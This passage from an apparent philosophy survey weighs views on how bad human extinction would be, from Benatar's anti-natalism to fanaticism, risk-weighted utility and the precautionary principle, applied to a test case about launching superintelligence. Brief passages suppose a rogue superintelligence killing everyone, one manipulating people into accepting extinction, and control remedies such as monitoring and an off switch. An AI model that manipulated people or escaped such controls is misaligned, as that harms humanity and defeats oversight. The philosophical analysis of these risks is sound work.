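Frick objects that the total view doesn't explain why humanity should last. On that view, trillions of people living at once, followed by extinction, would be just as good as the same number living equally well over millions of years. He thinks humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that one can cherish such a thing without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is like a forest. Someone who loves a forest need not want more forests, but must want new trees, since the old ones die. Respect for humanity therefore requires some new people, though it is unclear how many.

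Other further-loss views focus on the achievements that extinction would prevent. Parfit described people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, and who would regret extinction because the greatest achievements may still be to come. Philosophers have also pointed to unfinished projects, such as a complete theory of the universe or a lasting world peace. Such a project gives humanity a reason to survive only until it is finished. That reason also depends on someone caring about the project, and a person-affecting theorist can reply that extinction would leave nobody to be disappointed.

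Scheffler argues that to value friendship or music is partly to want it to continue, so someone who values human activities has a reason to regret that they will end, even if the end comes after that person's own death. This seems right as a description of people. But it shows only that extinction is bad from the standpoint of those who value these things now, and an equivalence theorist can accept that by treating it as a harm to the living.

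The German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humans are the only beings known to be able to take responsibility for what they do, so if they disappeared, morality would disappear too. He concluded that people must not act in ways that destroy the future possibility of life capable of responsibility. Unlike the total view, his argument gives no reason to have a large population, only to ensure that such life continues. A critic could reply that responsibility is needed when there are people to protect, and that a world with nobody in it has no unmet need for it.

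Extinction might also wrong the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020) argue that earlier generations sacrificed their lives and livelihoods to benefit later ones, and that causing extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This would count against extinction even if everyone now alive agreed to it. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, responds that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. For example, a soldier who died to free a country in 1945 benefited several generations, even if no more follow. She adds that the argument assumes without support that being brought into existence is an important benefit.

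### Pro-extinctionist views

The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would have been better if none of us had been born. He argues from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain:

| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good that there is none, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad that there is none, because nobody misses it |

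Existing therefore has both an advantage and a disadvantage, while never existing has only an advantage. Benatar infers that coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone whose life is delightful apart from a single pinprick. If no more people were born, nobody else would suffer that harm, so a world without humans would be better.

He still forbids killing. In his view, a life that was not worth starting can be worth continuing, because someone who already exists has interests that death would frustrate. He distinguishes killing-extinction from dying-extinction, in which people stop having children and die naturally, and accepts only the latter. The last generation might suffer badly without younger people to look after them, so he allows that people should perhaps have a few more children to phase humanity out gradually.

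Other pro-extinctionists base their view on the amount of suffering in the world or the damage people do to other species. Only fringe groups want to kill everyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children for the sake of the environment but rejects any method that would cut lives short.

A common objection to Benatar is that he applies different standards to pain and pleasure. He counts the absence of pain as good even when there is nobody for whom it is good, but he doesn't count the absence of pleasure as bad when there is nobody for whom it is bad. He replies that this asymmetry explains things most people already believe, such as that it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not wrong to refrain from creating one who would be happy. But a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits may also explain these beliefs. That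 explanation seems better because it doesn't imply that a pinprick is enough to make a wonderful life not worth starting.

### Painless extinction and voluntary childlessness

The disagreements are easier to see in cases without violence. In the last column of the table below, people die out naturally and conscious, happy machines take their place. This is not human extinction in the strict sense, because humanity has successors.

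| View | Everyone dies instantly and painlessly | Everyone freely stops having children | Happy machines gradually replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, if death harms those who die | Not bad, unless the last generation suffers | Not bad, unless the last generation suffers |
| Total view | Very bad | Very bad | Possibly better than survival |
| Humans matter for their own sake | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad |
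| Benatar | Very bad for those killed, but better afterwards | Better than survival | Bad, if the machines can suffer |

Epicurus argued that death cannot harm anyone, because the dead no longer exist. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has to accept that there would be nothing bad about a machine killing everyone instantly in their sleep. Most philosophers think instead that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would have had. A 30-year-old killed painlessly, for example, might lose 50 good years. An equivalence view needs an account like this to be plausible. So does Benatar's view, since without one he would have no objection to killing everyone painlessly for their own good.

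The views differ most sharply on childlessness. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", while Narveson would not consider it a crime at all. Kellis and Torres worry that health professionals with a further-loss view might be inclined to restrict contraception if the population were collapsing. This doesn't follow from the view alone, because someone can think voluntary extinction would be an enormous loss and still deny that anyone may force others to have children.

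Suppose a superintelligence convinced everyone that Benatar was right. An equivalence theorist would have to ask whether it had persuaded people with good arguments or manipulated them, whereas on the total view the loss from extinction would be the same either way.

### Replacement by AI successors

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) think humans have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that humanity should try to avoid extinction. If climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they propose humanoid robots as successors, which could preserve part of that value by learning to reproduce people's knowledge, character and behaviour. The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça believe the machines would still have more than ordinary instrumental value, since they could behave morally and might one day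 restart life on Earth or help conscious beings evolve again. Lavazza and Vilaça even suggest that a superintelligence that killed everyone could count as a kind of "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it.

The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether creating unconscious successors to humans could have any value. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* that such successors would be witnesses to what humans had done and could work towards bringing consciousness back. They agree with Glannon that machine learning cannot guarantee successors better than humans, since people would design them using human ideas of what is good.

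*AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024) raises two further problems. One is that the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. The other is that the plan would be especially weak against a rogue superintelligence, which might want the successors' computers for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of successors might be able to stop it, but Erler points out that an AI network with that ability could presumably have saved the humans too. He also doubts that the rogue superintelligence, built as a tool and now pursuing its goal in a perverse way, would itself have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

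Erler also worries that our successors might not be conscious. He asks how many people would choose to live longer if they spent the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if they wrote great books or became brilliant pianists. If few would, it is hard to see much value in a world of such activity with nobody to experience it. He grants that on some theories a person could survive as an unconscious machine with the same memories and desires, but he finds their assumptions unpersuasive. He thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

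Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that people can try to prevent extinction while also preparing successors, just as someone can drive carefully and still buy insurance. They stress that they don't want to hasten extinction. This reasonably answers the charge of giving up too early, but it doesn't remove the doubt about consciousness. A machine that feels nothing may be worth building because it might bring conscious life back, but it would then be valuable mainly as a means, and its value would depend on how likely it is to succeed.

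Even if the machines were conscious, philosophers would still disagree about how bad it would be for them to replace humans. On the total view, enough happy machines could make up for the loss of humans, or more than make up for it. On Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity, a world of intelligent machines without people is no better than extinction. An equivalence theorist would object just as strongly to the killing of 8 billion people whatever came afterwards.

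### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Parfit's prediction about what most people think went untested for decades. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Those who chose the second difference were counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

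Other groups answered the same question about different scenarios. One group read about a catastrophe whose victims were zebras. Another read about one that made people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and a fourth read that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

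| Scenario | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die, no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Humans become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad, at least when they have no further information. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term consequences. The evidence for the second claim is stronger, because the difference between the sterility scenario and the basic scenario, which supports the first, was not statistically significant in the US sample. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

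These results do not show that further-loss views are correct. Reading that the future will be wonderful may correct an oversight, or it may just push people towards one answer. But the results do make it risky to argue for either view by appealing to what everyone thinks, since a few sentences of description change which answer the majority gives.

The same team ran the replications with the US and student samples, and no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. The closest later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the earlier one. Between 66% and 70% of its US and Chinese participants said that extinction within 100 years would be bad, compared with 78% of US participants in 2019. The lower figures don't show that people have become less worried, because participants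 in the later study could also answer "neither good nor bad", and between a fifth and just over a quarter did.

Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. On average, people thought painless extinction was bad, but less bad than painful extinction. Many people therefore seem to care about losses beyond the deaths themselves when asked about them directly, even if they don't think of them when comparing death tolls. US participants still gave reducing the risk a middling priority, ranking it below improving health care, education, and law and order, but above improving transport.

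### The test case

Waiting ten years lowers the extinction risk by four percentage points, which prevents an expected 320 million deaths among the 8 billion people alive. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people are also at stake, waiting saves an expected 20 trillion lives as well.

On an equivalence view, only deaths among the living count. Either date could then be better, depending on how quickly the cures arrive, as in the first calculation for the test case. If the cures prevented every ordinary death from the first day, launching now would save about 300 million more lives than waiting.

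The total view favours waiting if the future would be good, even if its population would be far smaller than Sagan's figure. If each future life counts as much as a life saved now, a 4% chance of saving the future outweighs 300 million lives when that future contains more than 7.5 billion people, even if an immediate launch would prevent every ordinary death. Sagan also assumed that nothing else would kill humanity for 10 million years. If other causes posed a 1% risk of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more years. With 8 billion people in each century, that makes 800 billion future people, and waiting would still save an expected 32 billion of them.

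Further-loss theorists who care about art, responsibility or humanity itself have no such totals, but the same threshold applies to them. They should prefer waiting, even on the assumption most favourable to launching now, if they think the further loss is at least as bad as 7.5 billion deaths, which would make extinction about twice as bad as the deaths it involves.

Benatar's view is the most awkward to apply. The dangers to the living are the same as for an equivalence theorist, but he would regard the 20 trillion people as better off never existing. If he added everything up, their absence would be a powerful reason to choose the riskier launch. He avoids this conclusion only because he also thinks it wrong to kill people for the sake of a better world, which is a claim about what is right rather than what is good.

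The larger the estimated number of future lives, the more a small change in extinction risk matters. Schubert and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate of at least 10 quadrillion future lives, which he considers conservative. If that many good lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 10 billion of them, more than the number of people now alive.

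## Weighing tiny probabilities against enormous stakes

In the small-probability variant of the test case, the one-in-a-million risk of launching now means an expected loss of 8,000 lives among people now alive. Counting Sagan's 500 trillion future people adds an expected loss of 500 million lives. Launching now is then better only if it would prevent more than about 80% of the 620 million ordinary deaths during the wait. With Bostrom's 10 quadrillion future lives, waiting is better even if the cures would prevent all of those deaths.

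Many people find this hard to accept. Expected value can favour waiting because of a 0.0001% chance that it helps, even when the decision-maker is 99.9999% sure that waiting will only let hundreds of millions of people die.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill defend a general version of this reasoning, called strong longtermism. They define it as the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the options close to best overall are also close to best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the near future (quoted in Thorstad 2023, *High risk, low reward*). But someone can believe that extinction would be an astronomical loss and still deny that a tiny chance of preventing it outweighs a guaranteed benefit now. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the strongest objections to their view, according to a summary of the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's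 *In Defence of Fanaticism*.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers often illustrate the objection with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger stops a woman in the street and asks for £50. In return, he promises to come back tomorrow and use magic powers to give her a trillion extra years of happy life. She thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected benefit is then one happy year, which is a bargain at £50. If she is more sceptical, he can promise more years to make up for it.

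She could reply that bigger promises are less believable. This protects her only if her probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is hard to justify becoming a trillion times more sceptical because he added twelve zeros.

Handing over the money is an example of fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough gain to any certain modest gain. In another summary of Wilkinson's paper, Harris gives the example of a donor with £1,500 who can either buy mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or fund a project to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but its expected value is higher if its success would be valuable enough.

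### The devil's offers

Rejecting fanaticism has problems of its own, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value.

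| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90.5% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 13,809 | 1 followed by 13,809 zeros | One in a million |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than one in a billion trillion |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night.

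There are three ways to respond. A reckless person accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that for any certain gain and any probability, however small, some finite prize would make the gamble better. A timid person refuses one of the swaps, and so holds that at that point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight drop in its probability. An intransitive person thinks that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. They might pay a penny for every swap, then pay to get the original ticket back, and start again.

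Nobody can avoid all three. If each ticket is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket must be better than the first.

The same argument works with future lives in place of extra years. A reckless decision-maker would give up humanity's secure survival and accept near-certain extinction for a one-in-a-million chance of a sufficiently enormous future. So while fanaticism can favour caution about extinction, it could also favour a dangerous launch if the machine had some tiny chance of making the future vastly larger.

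### Ignoring small probabilities

One way to refuse the later swaps is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that such cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero", and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended a similar rule. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the decision-maker in the small-probability variant can treat the risk as zero and launch now.

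Beckstead and Thomas consider the simple version of this rule fatally flawed because it depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Someone could divide the 5% risk in the main test case into 100,000 equally likely scenarios, each with its own weapon and date. Every scenario would have a probability of one in two million, so the rule would let the decision-maker ignore them all.

A better version ranks the outcomes from worst to best and sets aside those at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, using them only to break ties. The risk of extinction is then 5%, however many scenarios it contains. But the threshold still produces strange results. If the chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives were just below the threshold, it would be no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one. The rule also allows bets nearly as wild as the ones it forbids.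 If the threshold is one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain gain.

It also matters whether the rule applies to outcomes or to the difference that one person makes. The engineer in the earlier example can lower a 10% extinction risk by one in a million. Under a rule about outcomes, her contribution counts in full, because the probability of extinction is far above the threshold whether or not she joins the safety team, but under a rule about differences it doesn't count at all. If 100,000 engineers could each remove one millionth, and each ignored her own contribution, nobody would join and the whole 10% would remain. This is one reason to agree with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, who argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat longtermism.

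### Putting a ceiling on value

One can also refuse a swap by holding that value has a ceiling. If the first ten billion years of happy life are almost as good as any number of years could be, extra years cannot justify even a slight loss of probability. A ceiling is more plausible for the years of a single life than for the number of lives saved, because the ten-billionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first.

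A ceiling also affects choices that involve no small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

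A ceiling on value does not rule out favoring long shots either. Suppose the people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors also lived wonderfully, but cannot quite rule out that someone falsified the records. If the records are accurate, the world is already near the ceiling, and a policy that helps everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records were falsified, could then be the better choice.

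In the small-probability variant, a ceiling doesn't reliably make tiny extinction risks less important, because the result depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the total value of the world, 500 trillion future lives might already come close to it. Saving 620 million people from ordinary deaths would then add almost nothing, whereas extinction would remove almost everything, so waiting would be better. If the ceiling instead limits the further loss from extinction to the equivalent of, say, 100 billion deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of that loss is equivalent to at most 100,000 deaths. Launching now is then better if it would save even a million people.

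### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule for people who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than expected value allows. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, introduces it with a birdwatcher named Sheila. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. But it seems reasonable for her to prefer the first.

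Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement over it, multiplied by a transformed probability of that improvement. If Sheila transforms probabilities by raising them to the power of 1.5, a 50% chance counts as about 35%, so the second reserve is worth only about 35 species to her. An exponent of 1 gives ordinary expected value. As the exponent rises, the rule approaches maximin, under which only the worst possible outcome matters.

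This rule does not prevent fanaticism. With an exponent of 2, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize counts as one in a trillion, but a prize a million times larger makes up for that. The rule also gives a small extinction risk more weight when the future would otherwise be good. In the variant, an exponent of 2 turns a 99.9999% chance of survival into 99.9998%, which doubles the weight of extinction. With Sagan's figure, the expected loss from launching now rises from 500 million lives to the equivalent of a billion. Waiting is then better even if launching now would prevent every ordinary death.

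The result is very different if the future could be worse than extinction. Pettigrew considers four futures, measuring their value in years of extremely happy life. The table's last column shows the weight Buchak's rule gives each future with an exponent of 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
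| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10<sup>11</sup> | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other futures in proportion. The expected gain is about a billion happy years, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But with an exponent of 1.5, the happy future gets only about a fifth as much weight as the miserable one. Preventing extinction then makes things worse, so a moderately risk-averse donor should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity.

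Pettigrew suggests that this might apply even to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines a climber leading seven others, who are roped to her and can't be consulted. Five of the eight would risk serious injury to reach the summit, and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, and infers that people should give extra weight to the more cautious when a decision could harm others. He doesn't take a position on what to conclude, but notes that many will see the result as a reason to reject either the theory of value or the consequentialism behind it.

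In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) answer that the climber should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also fits the case of a patient who agrees to a risky but beneficial operation. Most people think the surgeon may go ahead without finding out how risk-averse the patient is in general.

They also doubt that anyone can defer to the risk attitudes of future people, because present choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a couple could have a child now, who might be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. Or they could wait and have a different child, who would certainly be fairly content but would grow up to love risk. By the first child's attitude to risk, the couple should have waited, but by the second child's, they should have gone ahead, so deferring to the child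 they have would always count against the choice they made.

Their most practical objection is that trying to hasten extinction might not make a miserable future less likely. People are unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, and war, engineered diseases or reckless AI development could leave survivors in terrible conditions. Working directly against dictatorship and other causes of lasting misery would be better, and could turn a bad future into a good one. This is a strong reason not to act on Pettigrew's argument, but it doesn't show that a risk-averse utilitarian would be wrong to prefer painless extinction if it were available.

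### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Every way of avoiding fanaticism has unwelcome implications, so fanaticism may be right. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that rejecting it is worse than accepting it. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must refuse some attractive trade-offs, like those the devil offers. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or treat absurdly small differences in probability as decisive.

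Another problem is that their choices must depend on remote events they cannot affect. How much good it does to save lives today might depend, for example, on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. On a view with a ceiling, a wonderful past would leave less room for improvement.

Uncertainty about the past makes this stranger. Someone might know that they would choose a long shot whatever archaeologists discovered about an ancient civilisation, yet reject it today because they don't know what the archaeologists will find. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is much more plausible than a view with these implications.

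In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines the arguments from remote events and from what one would choose after learning more. He points out that the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism, although restricted versions support it. This weakens Wilkinson's case, because a defender of fanaticism must explain why the principles hold only in the cases that support it.

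Fanaticism also has serious problems. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, even though every possible result is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore trade any result for another play, and would know this before seeing the result. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either faces a gamble of this kind or must give up the even more obvious principle that one option is at least as good as another overall if its result is at least as good in every case.

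They also show that a fanatic is hard to stop once infinite value is possible. Suppose a civilisation could use its resources either to build a utopia or to look for a way of creating infinite value, and its scientists are almost sure the search is hopeless. A fanatic would keep searching as long as any chance remained, so the utopia might never be built.

### How dangerous later centuries would be

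Saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another will soon destroy it. The arguments so far don't account for this, since they take the size of the future as given. Thorstad uses the risk of later catastrophes to challenge the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, without questioning the total view or the use of expected value.

His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v*. It has a probability of 1 − *r* of gaining another *v* in the next century, (1 − *r*)² in the century after, and so on. The sum is:

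*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

If *r* is 20%, surviving this century is worth 5*v*. Lowering this century's risk by four percentage points is worth 4% of that, or 0.2*v*. Removing the whole 20% would be worth exactly *v*, the value of one century of human life. A higher constant risk makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable, so pessimism about the future weakens the case for preventing extinction.

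The result changes if the danger is temporary. In the table, humanity survives this century and then faces a different risk in each later one. The last column is based on 8 billion people living in each century.

| Risk in each later century | Value of surviving this century | Value of a four-point cut now | Expected lives saved by the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*v* | 0.2*v* | 1.6 billion |
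| 1% | 100*v* | 4*v* | 32 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000*v* | 40*v* | 320 billion |
| 0.01% | 10,000*v* | 400*v* | 3.2 trillion |

Someone who thinks that present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value therefore needs what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period after which the risk will fall to a very low level. The period has to be short. Thorstad calculates that if the risk will eventually fall to 0.01%, removing a tenth of a 20% risk this century is worth 160*v* if the danger lasts two centuries, but only 3*v* if it lasts twenty, because humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving all twenty.

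Even if the next century were worth twice as much as this one, the one after that three times as much, and so on, the four-point cut at a constant 20% risk would be worth only *v*.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and governments underinvest in protection that benefits the whole world. Colonies on other planets would help against asteroids, but much less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there.

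He sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. This is the most important possibility for the test case, because a successful launch might produce a machine that could prevent wars, pandemics and rival superintelligences. But it would also make waiting riskier. Suppose other dangers pose a 20% extinction risk per century until the launch, and a successful launch ends them. Waiting ten years then adds about 2.2 percentage points of risk, which cancels more than half of the four-point gain.

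Economists have reached a similar result about incentives. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model extinction risk as a reason to value the future less, since people may not be there to enjoy it. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too. In the model, people who believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it.

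### What changes at a risk of 5%

The main test case doesn't resemble Pascal's mugging, because a 5% risk is above any sensible threshold for ignoring risks. Thorstad's result also matters less here. Even with a constant 20% risk in every later century, the four-percentage-point cut in risk saves an expected 1.3 billion future lives, far more than the roughly 300 million living people an immediate launch could save at most. The total view therefore still favours waiting if those future lives would be good, although the advantage is no longer astronomical.

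In the small-probability variant, by contrast, Thorstad's model can determine whether launching now is better. With the same later risk, an immediate launch would mean only about 32,000 fewer expected future lives. Even if the later risk were 0.01% per century, the loss would be about 80 million, so launching now would be better if it prevented more than about 13% of ordinary deaths over the decade.

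Attitudes to risk still matter when the chance of extinction is 5%, even for someone who counts only the living. If the cures would work from the first day, ordinary expected value favours launching now, with 400 million expected deaths against 700 million for waiting. With an exponent of 2, Buchak's rule raises the weight of extinction from 5% to 9.75% for launching now, and from 1% to about 2% for waiting. Both options are then as bad as about 780 million deaths. Slightly greater risk aversion, or slightly slower cures, would make waiting better.

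Pettigrew's problem also remains, since it depends on how bad the future might be rather than on how likely extinction is. The odd effects of a ceiling on value remain as well, since they arise even at 50-50 odds.

An argument can also depend on a tiny probability through its estimate of the future population, even when the extinction risk is 5%. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will spread across the galaxy and that 10<sup>30</sup> people will live there. That possibility alone adds 10<sup>24</sup> expected lives, far more than everything else in the calculation. The case for waiting holds without this possibility, because a far smaller future is enough to outweigh even the fastest possible cures.

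## Applying the precautionary principle

The calculations so far all start from a probability of extinction, but published estimates range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. The precautionary principle is for decisions in which nobody has a reliable probability. Its basic idea is that people should sometimes guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it is real.

Economists distinguish risk from Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight's 1921 work. A roulette player faces a risk, because anyone can work out the odds. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Some economists deny that this ever happens, since a person's choices always imply some probability. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political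 scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare and that people can usually name a range, which is sometimes enough to decide. Suppose that only deaths among the living count, and that a successful launch would end ordinary deaths at once. Waiting ten years is then better only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 7.75 percentage points. If experts agree that the reduction is between one and five points, launching now is better, but a range of one to 30 points would be too wide to settle the choice.

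Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't help either, because the probability of extinction then depends on how the possibilities are listed. Someone who lists only survival and extinction gives extinction a 50% chance, while someone equally ignorant who lists survival and three ways of going extinct gives it 75%.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides the principle into three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should then do. The table shows three example settings for superintelligence.

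| Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious harm | It is possible | Ban superintelligence |
| Extinction | There is some scientific evidence | Postpone the launch until the risk is at most 1% |
| Extinction | Experiments have shown the dangerous behaviour | Launch, but with monitoring and an off switch |

People who accept the precautionary principle can still disagree widely about how to apply it. The economist Alan Randall, whose version appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, would require less evidence to justify a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. By that standard, a six-month pause for testing needs less justification than a permanent ban, because the tests may show whether the pause was necessary.

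### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A strong version, as Sunstein describes it, requires regulation of anything that might harm people or the environment, no matter how speculative the evidence or how high the cost.

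Sunstein considers the weak version trivial because no sensible person demands certainty before taking precautions, but people have often demanded something close to it. For years they disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. Steel also argues that the weak version rules out any decision method that can fail to reach a decision for lack of knowledge, such as a cost-benefit analysis that requires probabilities. For superintelligence, the weak version rules out the argument that nobody should slow down until someone proves that the machine would kill us.

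Steel supports precaution with historical evidence. He examined cases that critics call excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all. In one case, the supposed excess was a warning label on American products containing saccharin. He concludes that delay is the more common mistake, especially when an influential group profits soon and the harm is uncertain or distant. AI companies fit that description well. Sunstein, however, points out that defenders of precaution used to cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

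A third type of precautionary principle applies only to catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. Its reasons are that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that uncertainty is different from risk.

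*There is no core to precaution* objects that precautionary practices vary too much to be ranked by strength. The objection has some force, because a version of the principle can require little evidence and still recommend only a mild remedy. "Weak" and "strong" are useful as rough labels, but stating the three parts is clearer.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and with the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems wiser. But if the first were 99.99999% likely to pay out, you might reasonably prefer it.

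Many economists object that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the probabilities, which they don't under Knightian uncertainty. He accepts that the objection can work when people know that the probability of disaster lies within some range of small values.

Gardiner would use maximin only under four conditions, three of which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls.

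| Condition | Test case | Small-probability variant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Fails as stated, but roughly true of real superintelligence | Fails as stated |
| The decision-maker cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees | Doubtful, since launching now might prevent 620 million deaths | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| The rejected option has an unacceptable outcome | Holds | Holds |
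| The threat is realistic | Holds | Disputable |

The second condition is the hardest to judge. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone who thinks this about extinction can accept the condition, and can add that waiting only delays cures by ten years. An equivalence theorist is less likely to accept it, because people who would die during those years can be saved only if the cures come sooner.

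In Steel's summary of Gardiner's rule, the precaution must also be certain to prevent the catastrophe. Waiting meets this requirement in the variant, where the later risk is zero, but not in the test case, where a 1% risk remains.

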